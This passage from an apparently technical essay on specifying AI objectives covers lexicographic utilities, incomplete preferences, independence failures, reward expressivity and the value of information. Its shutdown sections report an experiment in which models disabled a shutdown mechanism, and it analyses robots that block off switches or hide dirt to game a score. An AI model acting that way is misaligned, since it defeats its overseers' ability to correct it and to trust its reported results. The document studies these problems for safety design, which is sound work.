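The preferences determine how small the memory can be. Pitis merges two histories if they end in the same state and lead to the same ranking of everything the agent might do next, and warns that this may leave uncountably many classes even when the environment has finitely many states. If there are also finitely many actions, there are only countably many finite histories, and so at most countably many classes. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, uses a stricter test for problems that end after a fixed number of steps. Two histories count as the same only if they share a current state, are equally good under every common plan for the future, and remain equivalent after any common next step. Haskell proves that the resulting memory is the smallest that still allows the agent to evaluate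 plans one step at a time. For the pill, both tests yield the three values of the counter. If every detail of the past matters to a preference, no histories merge and the memory grows with every step.

A designer who knows what the agent should remember can build the counter in. Otherwise, the agent has to learn what to remember from rewards that seem inconsistent, because the same action in the same visible state is rewarded only some of the time. The algorithms in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* let an agent infer a suitable automaton from experience and add the automaton's state to its observations. An agent that treats such rewards as Markov will keep giving pills or bringing coffee at the wrong times.

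## What an objective looks like when an axiom is given up

If a goal breaks one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, no utility function fits it, even one defined over full histories, so adding memory to the state doesn't help. Few people want to give up transitivity, since a cyclic ranking may leave an agent with no best option. Continuity, completeness and independence all have serious critics, and dropping each one leads to a different kind of objective.

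### Continuity: goods that outweigh others without limit

Suppose a robot ranks a clean kitchen above a dirty one, and a dirty one above injuring someone. Continuity then implies that some chance of injury is small enough to accept for the sake of a clean kitchen. The best argument for the axiom is that people take such chances all the time. Someone who drives across town for a cheaper kettle slightly raises the chance of killing a pedestrian, and few of us would call the trip a mistake. The best argument against it is that a large enough gain outweighs any finite penalty on injuries, and a capable system may find gains far larger than the designer foresaw.

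Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that without continuity, expected utility still represents preferences that satisfy the other three axioms, but the utility of an outcome is now a vector, or list of numbers. The agent compares vectors lexicographically, which means that it compares the first entries, moves to the second only if the first are equal, and so on. For example, it prefers an outcome with utility (1, 0) to one with utility (0, 1,000,000).

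No single number can represent this ordering. Suppose a function f put all pairs (x, y), with x and y between 0 and 1, in the right order. For each x, f(x, 0) would be less than f(x, 1), and some fraction would lie between them. The gaps for different values of x can't overlap, so each x would have a different fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so no such f exists.

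Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extended Hausner's theorem to histories in a Markov decision process, the standard model in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of what happens next. Their histories are sequences of events, and their memorylessness axiom is looser than the 2022 version. An event must either leave the ranking of futures as it was or make all futures equally good, so an event can now end an episode. They state that preferences satisfy this axiom, completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if

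u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ)

Here e is an event, τ is the history that follows it, and r(e) is a vector of rewards. Γ(e) is a matrix that replaces the discount. It is zero if e ends the episode, and otherwise has positive numbers on the diagonal and zeros above it, so a lower level never affects a higher one. The entries below the diagonal can be anything. Adding any multiple of a vector's first entry to its second doesn't change the ranking, because the second entry matters only when the first entries are tied, and then both options get the same addition. A process with rewards of this form is a lexicographic Markov decision process.

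The theorem as printed states that the number of levels is finite, which is too strong when there are infinitely many histories. For example, the only event might be one more day of operation, and an agent might prefer any chance of n + 1 days, however small, to n days for certain. These preferences can satisfy all four axioms, but each extra day needs a new level above all the earlier ones. This problem doesn't affect the two-level case, which is the paper's main focus.

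Continuity fails when one outcome is so catastrophic that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. It still holds among safe lotteries. The agent prefers the lottery with the lower chance of catastrophe, and compares expected ordinary value only when those chances are equal. Utility is then a pair of numbers, (−1, 0) for the catastrophe and (0, v) for a safe outcome with ordinary value v.

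For example, let washing up have an ordinary reward of 10, and suppose the robot then fries dinner. Frying is worth 20 if all goes well, but one time in ten it starts a fire that injures someone. Frying alone has utility (−0.1, 18), since 0.9 × 20 = 18. The matrix for washing up has 1 and 0 in its first row, and 10 and 1 in its second. The formula gives

- first entry: 0 + 1 × (−0.1) = −0.1
- second entry: 10 + 10 × (−0.1) + 1 × 18 = 27

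The middle term in the second line removes the 10 points for washing up in the cases that end in a fire, where nothing but the fire counts. This leaves the chance of safety times the total value if safe, 0.9 × 30. If the robot boils dinner, the chance of fire is 9.9% and the meal is worth only 1, so the utility is (−0.099, 9.911). The robot therefore boils dinner, and would do so even if frying were worth 20 million.

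The main objection to lexicographic objectives is that an agent that puts safety first would do nothing if that were perfectly safe. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* gives the example of a robot that won't fetch coffee by car, because driving always carries some chance of killing someone. When every option carries some risk, exact ties in safety are rare, so the lower level of the objective hardly ever affects the choice.

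An obvious repair, treating small differences in safety as ties, can break transitivity. Suppose differences of up to 0.6 percentage points count as ties, and three plans have safety of 99%, 98.5% and 98%, with ordinary values of 1, 2 and 3. The second plan beats the first on value and the third beats the second on value, but the first beats the third on safety.

A large finite penalty often gives the same ranking as the lexicographic rule. For example, if the chance of injury always comes in whole percentage points and ordinary values lie between 0 and 100, any penalty above 10,000 per injury is large enough. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed, and that objectives with no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice. The penalty and the lexicographic rule can rank options differently when gains have no known upper limit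 or when risks can be arbitrarily close together.

Giving up continuity changes little in the theory of planning. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a finite lexicographic process always has a policy that is best from every starting state, needs no randomisation and depends only on the current state. Their proof requires every diagonal entry of the matrices to be below 1, so the result doesn't directly cover the safety example, where the first diagonal entry is exactly 1. With a fixed time limit, the robot could still find a best plan by working backwards from the last step.

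### Completeness: when neither option is better

Completeness allows an agent to be indifferent between two options but not to leave them unranked. A small improvement to one option can show which is the case. If an agent is indifferent between an apple and a banana, it must prefer the apple plus a penny to the banana. If the agent does not rank the two fruits, it may still not rank them after the penny is added.

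Suppose an owner cares about clean floors and quiet but has no fixed rate for trading one against the other. The robot can vacuum now, which scores 5 for cleanliness and 0 for quiet, or wait, which scores 0 and 4. We can represent such preferences with a set of utility functions, here one for each concern. We then rank A at least as high as B only if every function gives A at least as high an expected utility. Under this rule, vacuuming and waiting are unranked against each other. Vacuuming and dusting together scores 6 and 0, so it ranks above vacuuming alone but is still unranked against waiting.

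Robert Aumann studied utility without completeness in 1962. Without that axiom, a set of utility functions can represent an agent's preferences, with one lottery ranked at least as high as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a preference relation can be represented this way if and only if it ranks every lottery at least as high as itself and satisfies transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity. The agent can use the set to rule out any option that another option beats, but not to choose among the rest.

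A forced choice may reveal very little about an agent's preferences, although completeness is usually defended on the grounds that an agent has to act. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* models a person who makes such choices by weighting the two concerns slightly differently each time. With a weight of 0.5 on cleanliness, vacuuming beats waiting by 2.5 to 2, but with a weight of 0.4, waiting wins by 2.4 to 2. An observer who assumes a single utility function attributes the reversal to error. If one option is better on both concerns, the person chooses it whatever the weight.

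This matters because people who compare answers to train language models usually have to pick one. The paper calls current alignment procedures "flawed from the start" for this reason and would let people say that two options are incomparable. In the off-switch game, a robot that is certain of its own estimate never defers to a person whose choices look mistaken. But the model doesn't show how many reversals in real data come from incomparability. Inattention also causes them, and a designer would need something like the penny test to tell the two causes apart.

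### Gaps that could make an agent accept shutdown

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has found a use for incomplete preferences. Thornley first proved that an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to stop anyone from pressing it, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to get someone to press it. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

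Thornley proposes giving the agent preferences between histories that end in shutdown at the same time, but none between histories that end at different times. For example, a robot would rather make three coffees than two before a shutdown at noon, but it has no preference between three coffees before noon and seven before a shutdown at six.

If the robot were indifferent between making three coffees by noon and seven by six, it would have to prefer seven by six to two by noon, because three by noon is better than two. It would then have a reason to delay the noon shutdown. So a robot that cares how many coffees it makes, but never prefers one shutdown time to another, must violate completeness.

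Most actions only change the probabilities of different shutdown times, so the robot also needs a rule for lotteries. Under Thornley's rule, the robot rejects an option if another does at least as well for every shutdown time and better for at least one. Suppose blocking the button takes as long as making one coffee. Blocking leaves the robot with one fewer coffee whenever shutdown comes, so it rejects that option, even if blocking would gain it many more hours.

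The rule doesn't exclude blocking the button if the robot can do so without giving anything up, so the proposal depends on resistance always requiring some sacrifice. The robot also wouldn't spend even one coffee's worth of time protecting the button from accidental damage. In a money pump, an agent with incomplete preferences ends up with something worse than an option it turned down earlier. To avoid this, the robot may have to stick to its earlier choices, and over a long series of choices it may come to act as if its preferences were complete. Training data that force a choice between every pair of options also push the agent towards completeness from the start.

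### Three desiderata for shutdown

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* approaches shutdown differently, by giving up continuity. It cites a 2025 experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several leading models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt is supposed to take priority.

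An act in this framework has two parts, [a, x]. The first is 1 if the robot shuts down and 0 if it keeps running, and the second is what it does about its task. The human's instruction, a*, is also 1 or 0. The paper states three desiderata:

- *D1*: if the instruction is to shut down, blocking the shutdown is always worse than complying.
- *D2*: if the instruction is to keep running, causing a shutdown is always worse than complying.
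- *D3*: the ranking of task options doesn't depend on whether the robot shuts down, and the ranking of shutting down against running doesn't depend on the task option.

By a standard result, D3 makes the utility additive, so it equals s(a) + v(x), where s(a) is the score for shutting down or running and v(x) is the score for the task. Let d be the difference between the best and worst task scores. Suppose first that s doesn't depend on the instruction. D1 has to hold even if shutting down is paired with the worst task option and running with the best, so s(1) − s(0) must be greater than d. By the same argument, D2 requires s(0) − s(1) to be greater than d. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 > 2d, which is impossible because d can't be negative.

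If s can depend on the instruction, the robot can get a bonus greater than d for following whichever instruction it gets. So an additive utility can meet D1 and D2 if and only if it depends on the context.

The contradiction doesn't depend on additivity, because any ranking that ignores the instruction would have to put shutting down above running and running above shutting down. The paper concedes that the result may look obvious but argues that it matters for learning. If the training data leave out the instruction, the robot learns whichever preference is more common in the data and always applies it.

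Choosing the size of the bonus is harder. If a task is worth between 0 and 100, the bonus must be greater than 100. With three tasks in a row it must be greater than 300, and no finite bonus is enough for an unlimited number. An infinite bonus would make the robot useless, because infinity plus 5 equals infinity plus 90, so the robot would rank good and bad work equally. The paper therefore uses a lexicographic utility, whose first entry is 1 if the robot complies and 0 if it doesn't, and whose second is the total value of the tasks. This works for any number of tasks. But "requires" in the title is too strong. The paper proves that the bonus and the lexicographic utility give the same ranking when the bonus is large enough, so a designer who can limit the total value of the tasks doesn't have to give up continuity.

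The remedy assumes that the robot recognises the instruction correctly, that people make mistakes only about the task and never about shutdown, and that shutting down is safe. An aeroplane's autopilot, for example, can switch off safely because there is a qualified pilot on board. The designer probably also has to build in the first level, since the paper finds that level hard to learn from preference data. The paper leaves open how to implement the scheme.

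The model also treats compliance as certain once the robot chooses it. If the robot could only make compliance more likely, a strict priority on compliance would lead it to put any amount of effort into raising the chance from 99.9% to 99.99%, for instance by constantly guarding its off switch.

D3 is also doubtful, because a robot that has shut down can't do the dishes. If shutdown lowers the value of the tasks, the robot has a second-level reason to stop the human from giving the shutdown instruction. D1 and D2 don't rule this out, because they take the instruction as given. Thornley's proposal aims to solve this problem by removing the robot's reason to care about when it shuts down.

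### Independence: risk and constraints

The strongest argument for independence is that it lets an agent plan for one branch of a lottery without considering the others, so a plan that was best before a coin toss is still best after it. This argument is closely related to the question of whether free information can ever do harm. The strongest argument against independence is that some goals concern the whole spread of possible outcomes, which can't be judged from any single branch.

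An agent can dislike risk without violating independence. If its utility is the square root of its money, a sure $25 has utility 5, and a coin toss between nothing and $64 has an expected utility of 4. The agent takes the $25 even though the toss is worth $32 on average. It satisfies the first four axioms but violates the fifth, because the value of the next dollar depends on how many the agent already has.

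Independence fails when the objective scores the lottery as a whole, as the variance penalty in the previous section does. The average of the worst tenth of outcomes is another example. Suppose one lottery scores higher than another on this measure, and we mix each half and half with a sure zero, where zero is the worst outcome. The worst tenth of both mixtures is all zeros, so the two mixtures score the same.

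Constraints on averages are a more common cause. Bowling and colleagues show that objectives in constrained Markov decision processes can violate both independence and continuity. In such a process, the agent maximises one expected total while keeping others within limits. For example, an autonomous taxi might have to earn as much as it can while using no more than 10 units of energy on average.

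| Plan | Expected fares | Expected energy |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8 | 14 |
| Steady | 5 | 10 |
| Wait | 0 | 2 |

Steady is better than fast, because fast is over the limit. If each is mixed half and half with waiting, the fast mixture earns 4 and uses 8, and the steady mixture earns 2.5 and uses 6. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the fast one is better, and independence fails. Continuity also fails. Waiting ranks between steady and fast, but every mixture of steady and fast is over the limit and therefore worse than waiting, so no mixture is exactly as good as waiting.

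The best plan for this taxi is to drive fast with probability two-thirds and wait otherwise, which on average earns 5.33 and uses exactly 10 units of energy. An agent that maximises expected utility never needs to randomise, since a mixture can't be better than its best component. Subtracting a penalty for energy use doesn't reproduce the plan either. At a penalty of two-thirds per unit, driving fast, waiting and every mixture of the two come out equal. At any lower penalty the taxi always drives fast, and at any higher one it always waits.

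The coin also shows a drawback of giving up independence. If it lands on "fast", the taxi has to use 14 units. Anyone who applies the limit again at that point will reject the plan that was best before the coin landed. Shakerinava and colleagues add that the best policy in a constrained process may depend on where the agent starts.

Without independence, the objective has no standard formula. If the ranking is complete, transitive and suitably continuous, some function of the whole lottery represents it, but that function can take almost any shape. A defender of the axiom can also say that the taxi's goal is only to earn fares, and that the energy limit restricts which policies it may use, much as the environment restricts which lotteries it can get. This is convincing if the limit comes from a regulator, but less so if the owner wants to save energy, because such an owner would presumably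 still care about energy use below the limit.

### What rewards and their rivals cannot express

Some goals satisfy the four axioms, but no Markov reward expresses them. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask whether a reward can express the task a designer has in mind. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of histories of a fixed length. For each kind, they prove that there are tasks no Markov reward can express in a given environment. They also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or show that none exists.

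One example from Abel and colleagues has two states, two actions and three acceptable policies out of four. Suppose a robot passes through the kitchen and then the hall, and can clean or skip each room. The owner accepts any policy except skipping both. Abel and colleagues normally require all acceptable policies to be equally good and strictly better than the rest. If skipping only the hall is as good as cleaning both rooms, the reward for skipping the hall must equal the reward for cleaning it. The same is true of the kitchen. But then skipping both rooms is as good as cleaning both, which violates the requirement.

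Rewarding the robot for each clean room removes the difficulty if acceptable policies may differ in value, but not if the owner wants *exactly* one room clean. A policy's value is the sum of what it earns in each room, so the two policies that clean one room have the same combined value as the two that clean both or neither. The first two therefore can't each be better than both of the others. Bowling and colleagues trace this kind of failure to their fifth axiom. A robot that remembers what it did in the kitchen can avoid the failure, as with the dog's pill.

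Several rewards together can express objectives that a single reward can't. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that for every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies, some vector of Markov rewards picks it out. In the example, one reward can count clean rooms and the other skipped rooms, with a minimum of 1 for each. Among deterministic policies, only those that clean exactly one room meet both minimums. But if the robot can randomise, a coin toss between cleaning both rooms and cleaning neither also averages 1 on each count, although it never leaves exactly one room clean. This violates independence, under which a mixture of two unacceptable options can't be acceptable. More generally, Bowling and colleagues note that vector rewards gain their extra expressive power by breaking at least one of the axioms.

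Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of specifying objectives and determined, for all 289 ordered pairs, whether the first can express the second. One formalism can express another if it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can, in every finite environment. Markov rewards are near the bottom of the resulting hierarchy, but many of the alternatives also fail to express some rankings.

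In linear temporal logic, for example, the designer writes a condition with terms such as "always" and "eventually", and the agent maximises the probability of meeting it. If the condition is that the vase never breaks, a robot that risks the vase with some small fixed probability at every step will break it sooner or later, so it meets the condition with probability 0, while a robot that never risks it can meet the condition with probability 1. Markov rewards with a constant discount below 1 can't express this jump from 0 to 1, because a tiny change in the policy changes their total only slightly. But Markov rewards can strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment, which temporal logic can't do because each policy either meets the condition or doesn't. Average reward over an infinite future ignores any difference that shows up only in the early steps.

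The formalisms at the top of the hierarchy can express almost anything, and one of them is just a ranking of all policies. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these is practical to optimise in general. Their comparison also covers only policies that depend on the current state alone. If policies may depend on the past, reward machines can distinguish some policies that formalisms near the top cannot.

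Being able to express more objectives isn't always an advantage, because some of the extra ones may not be worth having. One ranking that Subramani and colleagues discuss counts all plans with at least a 50% chance of success as equally good, and all others as equally bad. This violates independence, because a plan that succeeds 60% of the time beats one that succeeds 40% of the time, but mixing each half and half with certain failure lowers the chances to 30% and 20%, which count as equally bad. This would be a terrible objective for a surgical robot, but a designer might want something close to it for a robot that might otherwise spend unlimited resources on raising its chance of success from 99% to 99.9%.

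## When an objective is independent of information and learning

A cleaning robot enters a room that is dirty with probability 0.5. It may look for dirt before deciding whether to clean, and cleaning always works. The owner could give the robot 1 point if it sees no dirt at the end, or 1 point if the room is clean at the end. Under both scoring rules, cleaning subtracts 0.2 points and looking subtracts nothing.

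If the owner scores the robot on the dirt it sees, the robot does best by closing its eyes and doing nothing, which earns 1. Looking would lower its average score to 0.9, because half the time it would find dirt and lose points for cleaning it. If the owner scores the robot on the real state of the room, never cleaning earns 0.5 on average, cleaning without looking earns 0.8, and looking first and cleaning only when necessary earns 0.9.

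Suppose the robot gets a worse camera, which misses dirt with probability m. Under the second score, cleaning only when it sees dirt earns 0.9 − 0.4m. This is better than always cleaning as long as m is below 0.25, and above that the robot should always clean. The best policy depends on the camera, but a clean room is worth 1 with any camera. Under the first score, a dirty room gets the 1 point more often as the camera gets worse, so the same number means something different. If the owner adds a sensor that smells mould, the first score isn't defined for the new observations.

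Both scores rank histories by expected utility, so both satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Those axioms alone therefore don't guarantee that an objective keeps its meaning when the sensors change. The designer also has to describe the outcomes without mentioning what the agent knows about them. Even then, whether the agent cares how and when it receives information depends on further assumptions, some of which are implicit in the notation for lotteries.

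### When the date of the news matters

One such assumption is the reduction of compound lotteries, also called the "no fun in gambling" axiom. An agent that satisfies it evaluates a lottery whose prizes are themselves lotteries by multiplying out the probabilities. For example, winning a prize if two fair coins both land heads is as good as a 25% chance of the same prize, even if one coin lands today and the other next week. The agent may use early news to plan better, but it places no value on the timing of the news itself.

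Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, gave axioms for agents that care about when they learn things. In the simplest case, some news arrives now and the rest later. For each piece of news that might arrive now, the agent calculates an option's expected utility x given that news. It then values the option by averaging φ(x) over the possible news, where φ is an increasing function. If the graph of φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. The agent prefers early news if the graph curves upwards and late news if it curves downwards.

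Suppose instead that cleaning subtracts 0.9 from the room's value, so a room that needed cleaning ends up worth 0.1. Under the real-state score, never cleaning gets 0.5 and looking first gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so the robot should look. But let φ(x) = √x, and suppose a robot that doesn't look finds out the state of the room only at the end of the day. Then not looking has the value √0.5 ≈ 0.71 and looking has the value 0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √0.1 ≈ 0.66, so the robot chooses not to look, even though looking carries no penalty and would tell it whether to clean.

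Expected utility cannot represent the preferences of the robot above even if each history includes the date of the news, so that "clean, as I learned at noon" and "clean, as I learned at six" can get different utilities. If the room is certain to be clean, √x gives it the value 1 whether the confirmation comes at noon or at six, and a room that is certain to be dirty gets 0 at either time. The utilities must therefore be the same for both dates, which would make an even chance equally good for both dates too. Yet the robot strictly prefers to hear about an even chance later. Its ranking depends on how uncertain it was while it waited, and therefore on the environment's probabilities as well as on what happened.

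People seem to have preferences about when uncertainty is resolved. Faria (2016), in *Time, Hope, and Independence*, describes hope as a preference for leaving uncertainty unresolved for longer, and argues that hope belongs to an option as a whole and shouldn't be counted as part of its separate outcomes. According to Faria, the model of Kreps and Porteus gives up reduction but keeps dynamic consistency, so the agent still carries out its plans. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) distinguish a purely psychological preference about timing from the practical value of learning one's income early, which helps with planning. Dillenberger (2010), in *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, starts from experiments in which people were more averse to a risk that resolved gradually, and studies agents that prefer to get all their news at once.

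It is harder to see why a designer would want a robot to have hopes or dreads of its own. An owner who hates suspense can reward the robot for reporting early, because the owner's receipt of the report is an event in the history and can have a utility like any other.

### Why free information cannot hurt an expected-utility maximiser

If an agent satisfies reduction and the four axioms, it never expects to lose by looking before it acts. I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967. Let k stand for the possible results of looking, with probabilities P(k), and let U(a | k) be the expected utility of act a given result k. The best the agent can do without and with the information is

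- deciding now: maxₐ Σₖ P(k) · U(a | k)
- looking first: Σₖ P(k) · maxₐ U(a | k)

An agent that decides now has to use the same act for every result k. The best act for each k is at least as good as that fixed act, so choosing after learning k does at least as well on average. It does strictly better if some result with positive probability would make another act better. In the first example, the best fixed act is cleaning, which earns 0.8 in either kind of room. The best act for each kind earns 0.8 in a dirty room and 1 in a clean one, or 0.9 on average. By the same inequality, a robot that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to wait for the person's decision.

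The idea is older than Good's paper. Frank Ramsey sketched a version in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and Torsell found another forerunner in a 1931 article (*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, 2024).

The proof rests on several assumptions, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" without them. First, looking must not change the state of the world or remove any options. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates this with a scene from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks that it is dry by lighting it. The theorem also depends on the learning rule, even though the objective doesn't, because the agent must expect to update its beliefs by conditional probability and then choose the best act. Someone who expects to be brainwashed into believing the opposite of whatever the experiment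 reveals has good reason to skip the experiment.

Whether an agent accepts free information also depends on how it evaluates acts, as Skyrms shows with a variant of Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves the box empty. A transparent box holds $1,000. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by the outcomes one would expect on learning that one will perform it. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, an evidential agent takes only the opaque box and expects $900,000. Suppose the agent may look inside first, and the predictor is just as accurate about agents that look. Whatever the agent saw, it would then take both boxes for the extra $1,000, and this would be evidence that the opaque box was empty. It would expect only 10% of $1,000,000 plus $1,000, or $101,000, so it declines to look. Good's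 theorem holds in its most general form under causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about.

Finally, the guarantee concerns the agent's own expectations. A misleading observation can still make things worse in a particular case.

### An agent that would rather not know

The independence axiom allows Good's proof to compare values within each branch separately and then add them up. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, proved a converse showing that an agent whose preferences are complete, transitive and continuous but violate independence will refuse free information in some situations.

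The autonomous taxi from the previous section, which may use at most 10 units of energy on average, shows how. Suppose a coin flip determines whether the taxi gets a passenger (heads) or has to wait (tails), and the taxi must choose a speed before it sees the result. As before, it prefers "fast if heads" to "steady if heads", because both plans stay within the limit on average and the fast one earns more.

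Now a dispatcher offers to reveal the coin before the taxi chooses. If the coin shows heads, driving fast would use 14 units for certain, so a taxi that applies its limit afresh will drive steadily. Accepting the offer therefore means driving steadily if the coin shows heads, while declining it means driving fast in that case. The taxi prefers the second plan, so it declines. It does so only because it foresees what it would do if it knew the result and has no way to commit itself to driving fast.

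Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, points out that the argument needs one coin that affects both options. If each option had its own coin and the taxi could see how both landed, it might gain by picking the option with the better result. So an agent that violates independence will sometimes welcome information, and Wakker's result shows only that it will not always do so.

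In the same set of commentaries, David Kelsey asks whether refusing information is irrational. Someone who might carry a gene that kills at around forty may prefer not to be tested, even if the result would change none of their plans. Wakker replies that if the result affected neither later actions nor later wellbeing, one should be indifferent to the test, and that the example seems to tacitly assume a change in wellbeing. Wakker admits that this kind of defence can look circular, since any refusal of information can be attributed to some side effect of receiving it.

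The economist Mark Machina objects to the assumption that the taxi starts afresh after the coin lands. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), he argues that for an agent that cares about whole lotteries, a risk it ran still counts after the danger has passed. The taxi accepted an even chance of sitting idle. If it still counts that chance after seeing heads, driving fast is still part of a plan that uses 8 units on average. The taxi then drives fast whether or not it knows about the coin, and the dispatcher's offer does no harm.

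This reply works, but the taxi now has to remember what might have happened, whereas the pill counter in an earlier section recorded only events that took place. Two taxis with identical histories could rank the same options differently because one had faced a coin toss and the other hadn't. It is also unclear how far back the taxi's memory must go, since yesterday's tosses and the risks of its first day on the road might count too. Irving LaValle, another of the 1989 commentators, adds that without independence an analyst can't cut a decision tree off at a convenient point and put a single number there, because what lies beyond the cut may change the ranking of the first moves.

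*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) defends such agents on other grounds. It argues that if an attitude to whole lotteries is part of what an agent ultimately wants, refusing information doesn't prove the agent irrational. This seems right about rationality, but independence still matters to a designer. It lets the designer write the objective first and add sensors later, confident that a well-functioning agent won't avoid using them. Without it, the designer has to know what information will arrive and when, or make the agent remember risks that never materialised. An objective that serves several people may raise a related problem if the weight it gives each person shifts with the evidence.

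### The agent's observations and the designer's

The reward hypothesis mentions a "received" signal. Bowling and colleagues note that the agent might compute this reward from its own observations, or somebody else might compute it and send it. They call a goal *subjective* if it ranks histories of the agent's own observations and actions, and *objective* if it ranks histories of what the designer observes. If the ranking satisfies their five axioms, a Markov reward expresses it in either case.

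What differs is who has to compute what. With a subjective goal, the agent can work out each reward and discount from its latest observation and action. With an objective goal, the designer works them out from the designer's latest observation. The designer can then either send both numbers or send a reward that already includes the discounts:

rᵢ = γ(ō₁) · γ(ō₂) · … · γ(ōᵢ₋₁) · r(ōᵢ)

Here ōᵢ is the designer's observation at step i. With a discount of ½ at every step, the agent would receive a third reward of 4 as 1. The agent only has to add up what it receives, and the designer only has to keep a running product of the discounts. In a common special case, the designer sees the full state of the environment and the agent sees only part of it. The reward can then depend on the true state and the agent's action, even though the agent may be unable to check it.

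In the dirt example, the score for dirt seen is a subjective goal, and the score for the real room can only be an objective one. A robot with closed eyes can't compute the second score, so the owner has to supply it. But if the owner sends it after every step, the robot can infer from a low score that the room is dirty. The score then acts as an extra sensor, which changes the robot's information structure. To keep the objective separate from the robot's information, the owner could withhold the scores until the job is finished.

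The word "objective" is also stronger than the definition justifies, because the ranking still concerns somebody's observations. If the owner checks the room from the doorway, a robot that sweeps the dirt under the rug gets a perfect score. This is the same problem as with the first score, with the owner's view in place of the robot's camera. To score the real state, the designer needs observations that reveal it, and the axioms don't provide them.

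### Judging a history before it has ended

Designers often learn an objective from people by showing them pairs of short clips of an agent at work and asking which clip is better. The clips stop before the task is done, so the answers depend on both what the viewers want and what they expect to happen next.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot that should reach a treasure quickly and gets a reward of −1 for each step. Suppose, for instance, that the robot starts on the second square from the left in a row of seven, with the treasure at the right-hand end. In clip A it takes one step left, to the edge. In clip B it takes two steps right. A viewer who thinks the left edge is a dead end expects six more steps after clip A and three more after clip B. The totals are −7 and −5, so this viewer prefers B. Another viewer believes that the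 row wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, and expects only one more step after clip A. The totals are then −2 and −5, so this viewer prefers A, even though both viewers have the same objective.

The most common way to learn from such choices assumes that people compare only the rewards within each clip. Under that assumption, everyone would choose A, which has the higher reward so far. A second method assumes that people compare how far each step falls short of the best available step. This works only if the viewers' beliefs are correct. If a viewer wrongly believes that the row wraps around, a learning agent that knows it doesn't will infer that there is something valuable at the left edge.

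Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, which is the sum of its rewards plus a value V for the state in which it ends. V stands for what the viewer expects from there on, and it may be wrong. They justify this score with two axioms, one about the viewer's ranking of lotteries over infinite histories and one that links this ranking to the viewer's judgements of clips:

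- *Reward representation*: some reward function r(s, a) expresses the ranking of lotteries. One lottery ranks at least as high as another exactly when the difference between their expected discounted rewards has a limit of at least 0 as the discount approaches 1.
- *Alignment*: there is an imagined future, consisting of a policy and a rule for how states change, such that the viewer prefers one clip to another exactly when the viewer prefers the first clip followed by that future to the second clip followed by that future. In the imagined future, the share of time spent in each state in the long run must not depend on the starting state.

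The alignment theorem has two parts. First, if both axioms hold, there is a pair (r, V) whose bootstrapped returns express the viewer's judgements of clips. Second, for any such pair, r alone expresses the viewer's ranking of complete lotteries. A learner can therefore fit both functions to the viewer's choices, discard V and keep r as the objective, without finding out whether the viewer's beliefs were true.

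The proof measures each reward relative to the average reward in the imagined future. The viewer's beliefs affect r only through this average, which subtracts the same constant from every step. This doesn't change the ranking of histories that all go on forever. Unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the proof doesn't require viewers to compare lotteries, because a long clip can mix states in almost any proportion.

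The second half of the alignment axiom is stronger than it looks because it rules out the belief that damage is permanent. If a viewer believes that an intact vase will stay intact and a broken one will stay broken, the long-run share of time spent with a broken vase depends on how the clip ends, which the axiom forbids. The average reward would also depend on the ending, so the constant would vary. The theorem therefore doesn't cover permanent damage, where one would most like to separate what people want from what they expect.

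Marklund and Van Roy also tested the method on two simulated viewers of a five-by-five grid. Both wanted a robot to reach one corner and stay there, but only one believed the robot could pass through the walls and come out on the other side. From the viewers' choices between three-state clips, the method recovered the same reward function for both. It took roughly 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the viewers' expectations were large compared with the rewards, and faster when both clips ended in the same state, since V then cancels out. The simulated viewers chose exactly as the model assumes, so the experiment doesn't test whether people judge clips this way.

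### When a means is mistaken for an end

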